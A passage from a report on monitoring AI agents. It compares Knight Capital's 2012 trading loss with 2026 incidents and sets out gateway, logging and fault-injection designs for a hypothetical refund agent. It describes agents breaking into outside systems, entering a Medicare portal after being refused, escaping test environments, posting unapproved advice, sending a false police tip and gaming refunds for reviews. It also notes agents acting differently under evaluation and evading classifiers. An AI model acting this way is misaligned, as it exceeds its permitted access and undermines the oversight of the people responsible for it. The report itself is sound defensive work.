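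### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has a well-documented example of a fast, repeated fault. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty program sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

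Knight had updated its order-routing program for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still had code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that had once turned that function on.

The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had moved the code that counted them in 2005 and hadn't retested the function. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the server kept sending new orders regardless of how many had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass this information to the router.

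An internal system began emailing staff about the fault at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before trading opened at 9:30 and the losses began. It sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening. One account holding them had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block new orders. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market.

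One of Knight's attempted repairs made things worse. Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated the old function there too. Going back to the previous version had seemed the natural response to a failure on the day of a new release. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

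Knight had also released its update in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the exchange's new service didn't start until 1 August, so those stages apparently included none of the orders that would have exposed the fault. A staged rollout tests a new version only if that version is used for its intended work during the rollout.

### What trading rules require

European rules address many of these weaknesses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. If Knight's loss had built up evenly, the firm would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds.

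Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm behind each order. Before releasing an algorithm, they must set limits, including on the number and value of orders. An automatic control must disable a system after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee switches it back on. Firms must compare their logs with the trading venues' records, a comparison that would reveal a mismatch between what a program reported and what it did.

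ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and traders can't lift it on their own. The shop could do the same, with a low alarm level that notifies an employee and a higher one that stops payments.

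Firms often split large trading orders into slices, and ESMA expects them to limit the whole order as well as each slice. The limit on total refunds per order follows the same principle. ESMA also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A shop that rents its agent from a software company would want the same power.

These rules show what a regulator considers necessary, but they don't prove that the controls work. A 2024 review, which followed a sudden price crash in Nordic markets in 2022, found that most firms checked orders before sending them, but ESMA judged that their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

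### How far the comparison goes

Trading programs and agents both repeat mistakes faster than people can follow. The operator may need to stop either system before understanding the cause, and a limit can work without a person only if it blocks the next action. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a trading model can add up to a large, untested change. Weekly edits to an agent's prompt could easily have the same effect.

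The comparison is weaker for recognising errors. Knight could have compared the number of shares its customers ordered with the number its router traded. The shop can check for duplicate refunds in much the same way, but no such calculation shows whether a photograph depicts a broken lamp. Five-second alerts would also help the shop much less, because its agent handles about one request in that time and the shop may not learn for weeks that a decision was wrong.

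Agents' actions are also harder to cancel than trading orders. Exchanges provide a standard way to withdraw an unexecuted order, while an agent may act through a payment company, an email service and a customer database, each with its own rules. In both settings, cancelling pending actions does not undo completed ones. Cancelling Knight's remaining orders would not have removed the billions of dollars in positions it had already built up. Knight could at least close those positions at a loss, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of an address.

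### How much real-time detection an agent needs

Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. How much of this monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes and reversibility of its actions, which the first section introduced, and on its affordances, meaning what its design lets it do.

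| Factor | Calls for more detection | Calls for less | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal and financial data | Scheduling or summarising | High, because it handles addresses and payments |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions and sent messages | Work in a test environment | Low, because it pays customers and writes to them |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools, memory that lasts between sessions | Predefined tools and workflows | Mixed: its tools are fixed, but its notes in customers' files last |

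The factors help in deciding which agents to monitor first, but not how much to spend on monitoring. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted system may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

Volume matters greatly for small errors that repeat, although it isn't one of the three factors. A single wrong refund of $80 is a minor loss, and a weekly review could be enough for an agent that handled ten requests a day. The shop's agent handles 20,000 a day, so it needs to be reviewed more often.

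### Restricting agents instead of watching them

Srikumar and Nguyen respond to the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They agree that restrictions matter, such as confining an agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment) or limiting its capabilities. But they argue that relying on restrictions alone assumes that a company can predict failures, while monitoring is meant for those it can't.

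The shop's fault partly supports this reply. The formal rule on policy versions would block the wrong refunds, but the shop would write it only if someone had realised that a saved copy could go out of date. Knight had made the same kind of mistake before. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using weekend test data after the market opened. According to the SEC, Knight added controls against that particular failure without considering more broadly how to block erroneous orders.

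However, some restrictions also limit failures that nobody predicted. A payment system that never returns more than the customer paid blocks excessive refunds, whatever their cause. The shop has to foresee the outcome it wants to prevent, but not every way it could happen. Monitoring requires foresight too, because somebody has to choose which signals to use and what to record.

Restrictions also make an agent less useful. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations often narrow an agent's possible actions until the agent fits a traditional risk assessment, which leaves it mostly procedural tasks. If the shop barred its agent from judging photographs, employees would have to examine every broken lamp. A fixed limit is better when the shop can state exactly what must never happen, such as a refund larger than the purchase. For the photographs, the shop would have to let the agent decide,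 then check a sample of its decisions.

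## How faults in real agents were found, and how late

The shop can calculate what the outdated policy cost because it knows when the wrong refunds began and when somebody noticed. Both dates are seldom available for real incidents. The table covers nine incidents, three of them in one row. The detection delay ends when the company running the agent recognised the fault, which may have been weeks before it told anyone else.

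| Incident | First faulty action | Discovery | Who or what found it | Detection delay | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Six to eight months | Full transcript |
| Three similar incidents with other Claude models | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three to four months for the earliest | Full transcripts |
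| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | OpenAI, reviewing old test activity | 54 days | OpenAI's records of the test |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Mid-July 2026 | About a week later | OpenAI and outside researchers | About a week | Unclear |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic, reading old transcripts | 72 days | Full transcript, and the tip in police records |
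| Meta agent's advice exposes internal data | March 2026 | The same day | Unclear | At most about two hours | The agent's post on an internal forum |
| Outage at Amazon's cloud business after an AI tool made a change (cause disputed) | December 2025 | During the outage | Unclear | At most 13 hours | Amazon's internal records |

For Meta and Amazon, the only figure made public is how long the exposure or outage lasted. That time includes the fix, so the detection delay must have been shorter.

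### A false tip about a murder

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal points out that the page didn't describe a suspect.

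Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not cover other forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change that view.

The police system treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Even without the filter, an employee would have reviewed the tip before anyone followed it up. But the filter did not show that an AI had made it up. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

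Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and shut down the testing process. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Some accounts give 8 October, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* identifies as the day the two sides met. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Almost 90% of that delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so faster reporting alone would have shortened it only slightly.

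Other runs repeated a similar mistake. In a separate evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but it submitted several of them because it expected another confirmation page. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* also relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department didn't process.

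A simple monitor could catch this kind of fault. If a test requires the agent to stop before submitting a form, the monitor can raise an alarm at the first submission, without anyone having to judge whether the form's contents are true.

### Finding the Medicare breach and reporting it

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it research public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that an Australian portal for Medicare statistics denied the agent some of the information it requested. The agent got in anyway and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

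Press coverage has focused on the 84 days that passed before OpenAI told the government. Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and on reporting by the Guardian. The exact day of discovery comes from TechRadar, while OpenAI says only "mid-August".

| Date | Event | Days since the agent entered |
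|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber security authorities | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Of the 84 days, 54 passed before OpenAI found the breach and another 30 before it was disclosed. OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, so its monitor for internal coding agents must have either missed the breach or not covered this test. Better monitoring could have shortened the time to detection, but not the delay in disclosure.

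OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An early warning might have been incomplete, but the agency could have used it to start checking its own logs a month earlier.

The government also lost time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes. Knight Capital's early warnings had also arrived as ordinary emails. The agency's own systems had not flagged the intrusion, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that officials are looking into why.

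Other companies have disclosed faults sooner after discovering them. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police and three days to start notifying the organisations affected by the incidents it found in July.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The July search began because of another company's incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident had reportedly gone unnoticed for about a week, according to Free Press Journal.

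Anthropic started checking its own tests two days after the disclosure, and reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these evaluations, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

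By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. They involved six runs, four of them against the same target. The earliest was from April, so evidence of it had been in storage for about three months or more. Finding it took roughly a day.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, when it knew only that some runs might have reached the internet. This weak evidence was enough under the rule in the previous section, because pausing tests does little harm.

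To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for the first search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. Reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have caught the incident, because it was not on the list of runs to check.

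Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs from helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The company doesn't describe them as customers' conversations. It first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those.

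The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the four incidents as the result of this search. Anthropic says that it already knew about all four, and that the search found them again but nothing else as serious. The search was therefore mainly useful as a check for further cases. It did not rule out milder ones, and Anthropic disclosed several in October, including the police tip.

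The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it read, it would have produced about 9,200 false alarms. Having people read all 9.2 million at ten minutes each would have taken about 1.5 million hours, or more than 750 years of full-time work for one person.

The Next Web argues that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. That is probably true, but most companies wouldn't need to. The shop's agent has 7.3 million runs a year, and each run is only a few thousand tokens long. Claude read more runs than that in the second stage alone.

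### What an unread transcript is worth

A transcript doesn't shorten the detection delay until a person or program reads it. The runs in the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered them months after they had ended. A monitor that alerted a person within 30 minutes of a faulty action might have let them stop a run before it did most of its damage.

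Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't say how large the sample was. If it had sampled one run in 100, the chance of including any of the six faulty runs found in July would have been about 6%. If it had sampled one in ten, the chance would have been 47%.

Stored transcripts are much more useful once a company knows what to look for. Anthropic could use them to work out which organisations to notify, even though the two it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Without the transcripts, it might never have learned that they were affected.

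Anthropic also changed its explanation because of the transcripts. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, partly because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. By September the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

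To test the first explanation, researchers restarted the models from saved points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An experiment like this requires the text the model had received up to the restart point, so a log listing only the names of the tools it used would not be enough.

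Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the transcripts. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The offline monitors would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, which they would have missed because they relied on the model's own account of its situation. Real incidents are better test cases than invented ones, but seven runs is a very small sample.

### Meta and Amazon

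The incidents at Meta and Amazon happened in everyday work, and both involved people acting on or approving what an AI tool produced.

The Information reported in March 2026 that a Meta engineer had asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours employees could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

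A monitor that checked only the agent's tool calls would have found a single forum post. A person made the change that exposed the data, and it would appear in a different log under that person's name. An investigator would need a record of where the advice came from to connect the change to the post. A check on who could open the data would have caught the exposure regardless of its cause.

Amazon disputes how far AI was responsible for its outages. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had caused a 13-hour interruption in December to a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. Amazon called this user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

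Both accounts can be right, since a tool can make a damaging change that badly set permissions allowed. But they lead to different fixes. Tighter permissions would limit the damage from the next such change, whether a person or an agent made it, while a better model would make the change less likely but would not limit the damage.

In March the Financial Times linked AI tools to a series of problems with Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools, and that none was caused by AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. The fault closely resembles the shop's, except that here a person could have caught the mistake before acting on it and did not.

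An outage is easy to notice, but finding its cause can take much longer, and outsiders can't settle Amazon's dispute without seeing the records.

### Surplus cans and good reviews

Two stories in a March 2026 CNBC report are the most relevant to repeated errors, but there is very little evidence for either. They aren't in the table because CNBC named neither company and gave no dates from which to calculate a delay.

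A drinks maker's AI system didn't recognise the company's products when they got new holiday labels. It took the unfamiliar packaging as a sign of a problem and kept ordering more production. By the time the company understood what was happening, it had several hundred thousand surplus cans. In another case, a customer persuaded a refund agent to grant a refund that the policy didn't allow, then left a good public review. The agent began granting more such refunds, apparently to get more good reviews.

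CNBC attributed the first story to an executive at a technology services company and the second to an executive at IBM. Digital Today repeated the IBM story, so the two publications aren't independent sources for it. Both executives work for companies that sell technology services, and neither story includes a log or a statement from the company it describes.

The stories are plausible, and the first describes a familiar kind of shared fault, in which the input changed in a way the system had not been prepared for. Comparing the number of cans produced with the number ordered would have revealed the fault early, even if no one knew about the labels.

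A model doesn't normally learn from one customer to the next, so in the refund story something must have carried the reviews back to the agent, such as a memory file, a score or further training. If the story is accurate, that connection was the fault, and an engineer would have needed records of what information from earlier runs the agent read to find it.

### Who noticed

Later searches found six of the nine incidents in the table. In all six, the people affected learned of the problem from the AI company. OpenAI and outside researchers both helped identify the Hugging Face intrusion, and it isn't clear what first revealed the faults at Meta and Amazon. The table has no clear case of a company's own live monitor detecting a fault as it happened.

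Outsiders' automatic systems reacted to some of the effects. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside computers had already run it. The spam filter in Philadelphia kept the false tip from investigators. Each system dealt with only one item and left the cause in place, and Anthropic learned of the incidents only from its own transcripts.

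Most of the discoveries also followed from a single event, the Hugging Face intrusion. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic's July search, which led to the work with METR that uncovered the January incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the intrusion. The police tip also came out of the transcript review that Anthropic started in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

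The delays therefore depended more on when the companies decided to look than on how hard the faults were to find. If the Hugging Face intrusion had happened in May, Anthropic might have found the April incidents within weeks. Regular searches, even monthly ones, would remove this dependence on an incident at another company and limit how long a repeating fault could keep causing damage.

### Why published incidents are a biased sample

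Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the table, but that doesn't show that their agents fail more often than others. A company can report only the faults it knows about, and it is more likely to know about them if it keeps transcripts and searches them.

Reporting rules don't fully solve this. US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. As The Next Web points out, these duties begin once a company knows about an incident. A company that searches harder therefore has more to report and faces more embarrassment, which could discourage searching unless the rules also require it. The Next Web also mentions researchers who say OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

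The detection delays are also biased, because the longest and shortest ones are missing. A fault from July 2026 that takes a year to find won't appear in any list until July 2027. Faults that a monitor catches within minutes rarely make the news. For instance, the public knows almost nothing about most alerts from OpenAI's internal monitoring.

The table draws on news reports, which mostly cover faults that monitors missed, so it can't show how many faults monitors catch. The study of Microsoft's cloud services is a better guide to how often monitors work because it started from the company's incident records.

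Most of the incidents also come from evaluations rather than work for customers. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic asked models to attack something and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Search Engine Journal adds that many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which give an agent a reason to try something unintended.

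A company might also hear about a fault sooner in real use. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain the same day, whereas nobody was waiting for the result of the run that produced the police tip. But Anthropic generally keeps the transcripts of its benchmark evaluations, and a company serving customers may have promised to delete theirs. If a fault benefits the customer, as the shop's outdated policy did, the company may have neither a complaint nor a transcript to search.

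## Building monitoring in before launch

In July 2026, Anthropic could find incidents from earlier months because it still had the transcripts. A company can write monitoring rules and train reviewers after launch, but they can check earlier activity only if the company kept the records.

### What a company can't add later

Suppose the shop launched its refund agent with ordinary server logs and began keeping full traces only in October, after an accountant questioned September's refunds. The shop could still use the payment company's records and the delivery dates in the order database to list most of the refunds that broke the 14-day limit. Without a record of which policy version the agent used, though, it would know roughly how much the fault had cost but not how to fix it.

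A baseline from before the fault is also hard to recover. If the shop started counting refusals in October, it would treat a count that was already too low as normal.

A new agent has no history to serve as a baseline on launch day. To create one, the shop could have the agent propose decisions on real requests for two weeks before launch, while employees make the actual decisions, and record both. The shop could then compare each proposal with a human decision, which it will rarely be able to do once the agent works alone.

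Links between actions and their effects are the hardest to rebuild. The shop pays about 750 refunds an hour. If one in ten is for exactly $80, the shop makes about six $80 refunds every five minutes, and a run with no recorded payment number could have made any of them.

### What can wait

Teams can add monitors, alarm levels, dashboards and new ways of grouping runs after launch, as long as the records contain the necessary data. If the shop had saved the policy version and delivery date for every run, a rule written in October could have found all of September's wrong refunds in minutes.

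In August 2026, Anthropic ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. They did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of an outside system.

A monitor added late can only find faults that have already done damage. A missing alarm delays detection, but the shop can add one a week later, whereas it can't recover a field it didn't record for runs that have already ended. This suggests that before launch the shop should spend more effort on its records than on its alarms.

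### Listing the failures

Designing the monitoring starts with a list of ways the agent can fail. Wang and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise before, during or after the agent carries out its task, which helps designers look beyond the tool calls. For example, the instructions may be ambiguous before the work starts, and afterwards the agent may treat a task as finished when it isn't.

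For each failure, the shop estimates how much harm one case does, how many cases to expect a day and whether it can undo them. It then chooses a signal.

| Failure | Severity | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an old policy | $80 a case, up to 400 cases a day | Policy version read, compared with the version in force | Hold the payment |
| Pays a refund twice | Up to $60,000 an hour if it affects every refund | Total refunded on the order, compared with the price paid | Block the payment |
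| Sends one customer's address to another | Rare, but impossible to undo | Addresses in the message, compared with the recipient's own details | Hold the message |
| Confirms a refund that was never paid | The customer waits for money | Confirmations compared with payments every hour | Pay, and alert an employee |
| Promises a discount the shop doesn't offer | Small, but awkward to withdraw | A language model that reads outgoing messages | Alert an employee |
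| Misjudges a photograph | One wrong decision at a time | A random sample that people review | Correct the case |

An ordinary program can compare the records in the first four rows. Detecting the last two failures takes judgement, so their signals will be slower or less reliable, and the shop should know this before it launches.

One signal may detect problems with several different causes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Singapore government's IMDA, describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Because their goals conflict, a customer can be promised a refund and never receive it. Neither agent has made an obvious mistake, but the hourly comparison of confirmations with payments would still reveal the problem.

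### Recording where every tool call must pass

The shop should collect these records at a gateway, a program that every tool call has to go through. Only the gateway should hold the credentials for the payment system. If someone connects an agent that bypasses the gateway, the agent's payment requests fail, so the shop notices the gap straight away.

For each call, the gateway records the agent's request, forwards it, and then records the reply. Because these entries come from the actual traffic, an agent that reports "refund sent" without having requested one leaves no payment entry, and the mismatch is visible.

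The shop has to decide what happens when the gateway can't write to its log. If payments continue, some will have no record, but if they stop, a full disk could halt every refund. Stopping payments while allowing lookups is a sensible compromise, because lookups don't change anything that would later need repair.

The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical maintenance agent with write access to nearly everything. A user with no authority over the firewall asks the agent to tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes them. In another scenario, an attacker acts through a trusted purchasing agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because they show only the agent's name. The gateway should therefore record whom the agent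 is acting for.

The gateway should also enforce approvals. IMDA prefers controls in the system to instructions in the prompt, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. For example, the gateway can block refunds above $100 that lack approval, even if the agent ignores an instruction to get it.

A gateway doesn't record the model's reasoning or the text in its context window, so the agent's harness has to save both. It also can't check what an outside service does after accepting a request.

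### Planting faults

The shop has now specified six signals but doesn't know how many faults they miss. Engineers can find out with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a known fault and observing the result.

The quicker method is to add invented traces to the monitors' input, such as one in which the agent promises a discount. This tests the monitors and the people who respond to their alerts. It can't reveal that a field is missing from the real traces, because whoever invented the trace will have filled that field in.

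The more thorough method is to run the agent in a copy of the shop's systems with pretend money and give it version 6 of the policy. This tests the agent, the gateway, the rule and the alert together. If the gateway doesn't save policy versions, the rule never fires, and the shop learns this before any customer is involved. But the test only works if the agent makes the mistake, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

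Suppose the shop plants each of the six failures 60 times, for 360 test runs. A fault counts as caught only if the response in the table happens. If two of the 60 false discounts get through, the observed miss rate is about 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 10%. For the rules on duplicates and policy versions, a single miss is a reason to stop and look for a bug, because a working rule should catch every case.

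The shop should also test its restrictions before deployment by attempting disallowed actions, as IMDA recommends. For example, it could send the gateway a $150 refund request with no approval and check that no money moves.

Planted faults test a monitor only on failures somebody thought of, and they tend to be easier to spot than real ones. A good score is therefore useful mainly as a minimum requirement, since a monitor that misses planted discounts is unlikely to do better with real ones.

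### Deciding who answers

If an alert fires at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 9:00 on Monday, the agent keeps applying the outdated policy for another 63 hours. At just under 17 wrong refunds an hour, that makes 1,050 wrong refunds, or $84,000.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, says companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that proof requires a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. The shop might name one employee per shift who may stop payments without asking anyone, and a second who gets the alert if the first hasn't responded within 15 minutes. If the shop can't afford weekend cover, the gateway should automatically hold suspect payments until Monday.

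### Making the launch depend on the results

The shop should write its pass marks down before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to adjust them to fit the launch date. They might be:

- The gateway stops all 60 duplicate payments and all 60 payments under the old policy.
- The language model flags at least 54 of the 60 false discounts.
- Every test payment leads back to one run, and every run to its payments.
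- An unannounced alert on a Saturday night reaches someone who can stop the agent within 15 minutes.

The figures are only illustrations. The person who decides whether the agent has passed should be able to delay the launch, and preferably should not have a bonus that depends on the launch. The launch can then begin with the agent handling a small share of requests.

Passing the test once isn't enough, because the shop will keep changing the model, the prompt and the tools. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on checking agents and similar systems by their main concern, and counts 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether a system stays valid over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the work, but they suggest that a company can't look up how long its test results will last. It is therefore safer to repeat the test with planted faults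 after every significant change.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of an organisation's agent activity that its monitors examine. If a monitor examines 80% of runs and catches 95% of the faults in them, it catches 76% of all faults when faults are spread evenly across runs. If half of the faults are in the 20% of runs it doesn't examine, it catches only 47.5%.

Gaps in monitoring are quite likely to be unevenly spread. Companies usually attach monitoring to their standard agent software, so the unmonitored runs come from bespoke set-ups, such as an engineer's own script, a trial of a new model or a contractor's system. People build these to try something the standard software can't do, and they are often less tested. OpenAI's small gap in coverage came mainly from such set-ups.

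The total is also difficult to know. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation creates more and more agents with nobody managing them centrally. The shop could compare its records with the model provider's bill. Its 20,000 recorded daily runs use 420 million input tokens. If the provider charges for 500 million, the shop has no record of 16% of the use.

Agents run by other organisations are harder still to monitor. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* tells agencies to monitor the whole system, including agents and tools in other organisations' systems. But Reid and colleagues point out that a company has less control with each boundary its agents cross. It can govern every agent within its own organisation, but on a shared platform it depends on rules agreed with others, and on the open internet there may be nobody to make such an agreement with. If a courier's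 agent negotiates with a shop's agent about a damaged parcel, the shop can record every message it receives, but not why the courier's agent sent it. The shop would have to ask for better records in the contract before connecting the two agents.

### Anthropic's retrofit

Until July 2026, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, in the cybersecurity evaluations that went wrong. It had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, so the gap was mostly in how much it checked.

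After the incidents, the company paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations and built a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, then resumed them.

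Training was more complicated because a model in training adjusts to whatever affects its score. A classifier that ended tasks could therefore teach the model to avoid detection instead of the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier to prevent this and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the meantime. At the end of August, some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier.

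The company also extended its monitoring of finished runs to most other internal uses of agents built on its leading models. It was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is isolated. It also asked them to run a continuous monitor, given a description of what the exercise allows, and to end any run that goes beyond those limits.

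This retrofit was possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which let it look for earlier cases, and because it could stop the work while it built the new controls. A shop that pauses its refund agent, by contrast, leaves 833 customers an hour waiting. Even for Anthropic, controls added in August could not block what the models had already done in the spring.

### Is it cheaper to build monitoring in early?

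Srikumar and Nguyen state that monitoring built after a breach is always more expensive than monitoring built in advance. They present this as a lesson from cybersecurity but give no figures for cybersecurity or for AI agents. The analogy is reasonable, since building monitoring late in both fields means adding sensors to a system already in use, but "always" is a strong claim to make without figures.

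Rao and colleagues cite a related precedent, software developers' long-standing practice of "shifting left", or moving quality checks to an earlier stage. Its use in software shows that the practice is workable and popular, but not what it saves with agents. They add that the existing tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. This was a large effort, but it doesn't show how much work monitoring takes either, because it began three months before the July disclosures and monitoring was only part of it.

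A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *B* be the cost of building monitoring before launch, *R* the cost of adding it after a fault, and *L* the loss from the fault in the meantime. Let *q* be the probability of such a fault and *m* the chance that early monitoring would catch it almost at once. A company that waits expects to pay *q*(*L* + *R*). One that builds early pays *B*, plus the same *L* + *R* if the fault occurs and the monitoring misses it. Building early is cheaper if:

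*B* < *q* × *m* × (*L* + *R*)

Suppose building monitoring in before launch costs the shop $30,000, adding it later costs $60,000, and the outdated policy loses the shop $448,000 over the 14 days it runs.

| Assumption | Building early is cheaper if the chance of the fault is above |
|---|---|
| Adding it later costs twice as much, and early monitoring always catches the fault | 5.9% |
| Adding it later costs the same | 6.3% |
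| Adding it later costs ten times as much | 4.0% |
| Adding it later costs twice as much, but early monitoring catches the fault only one time in ten | 59% |

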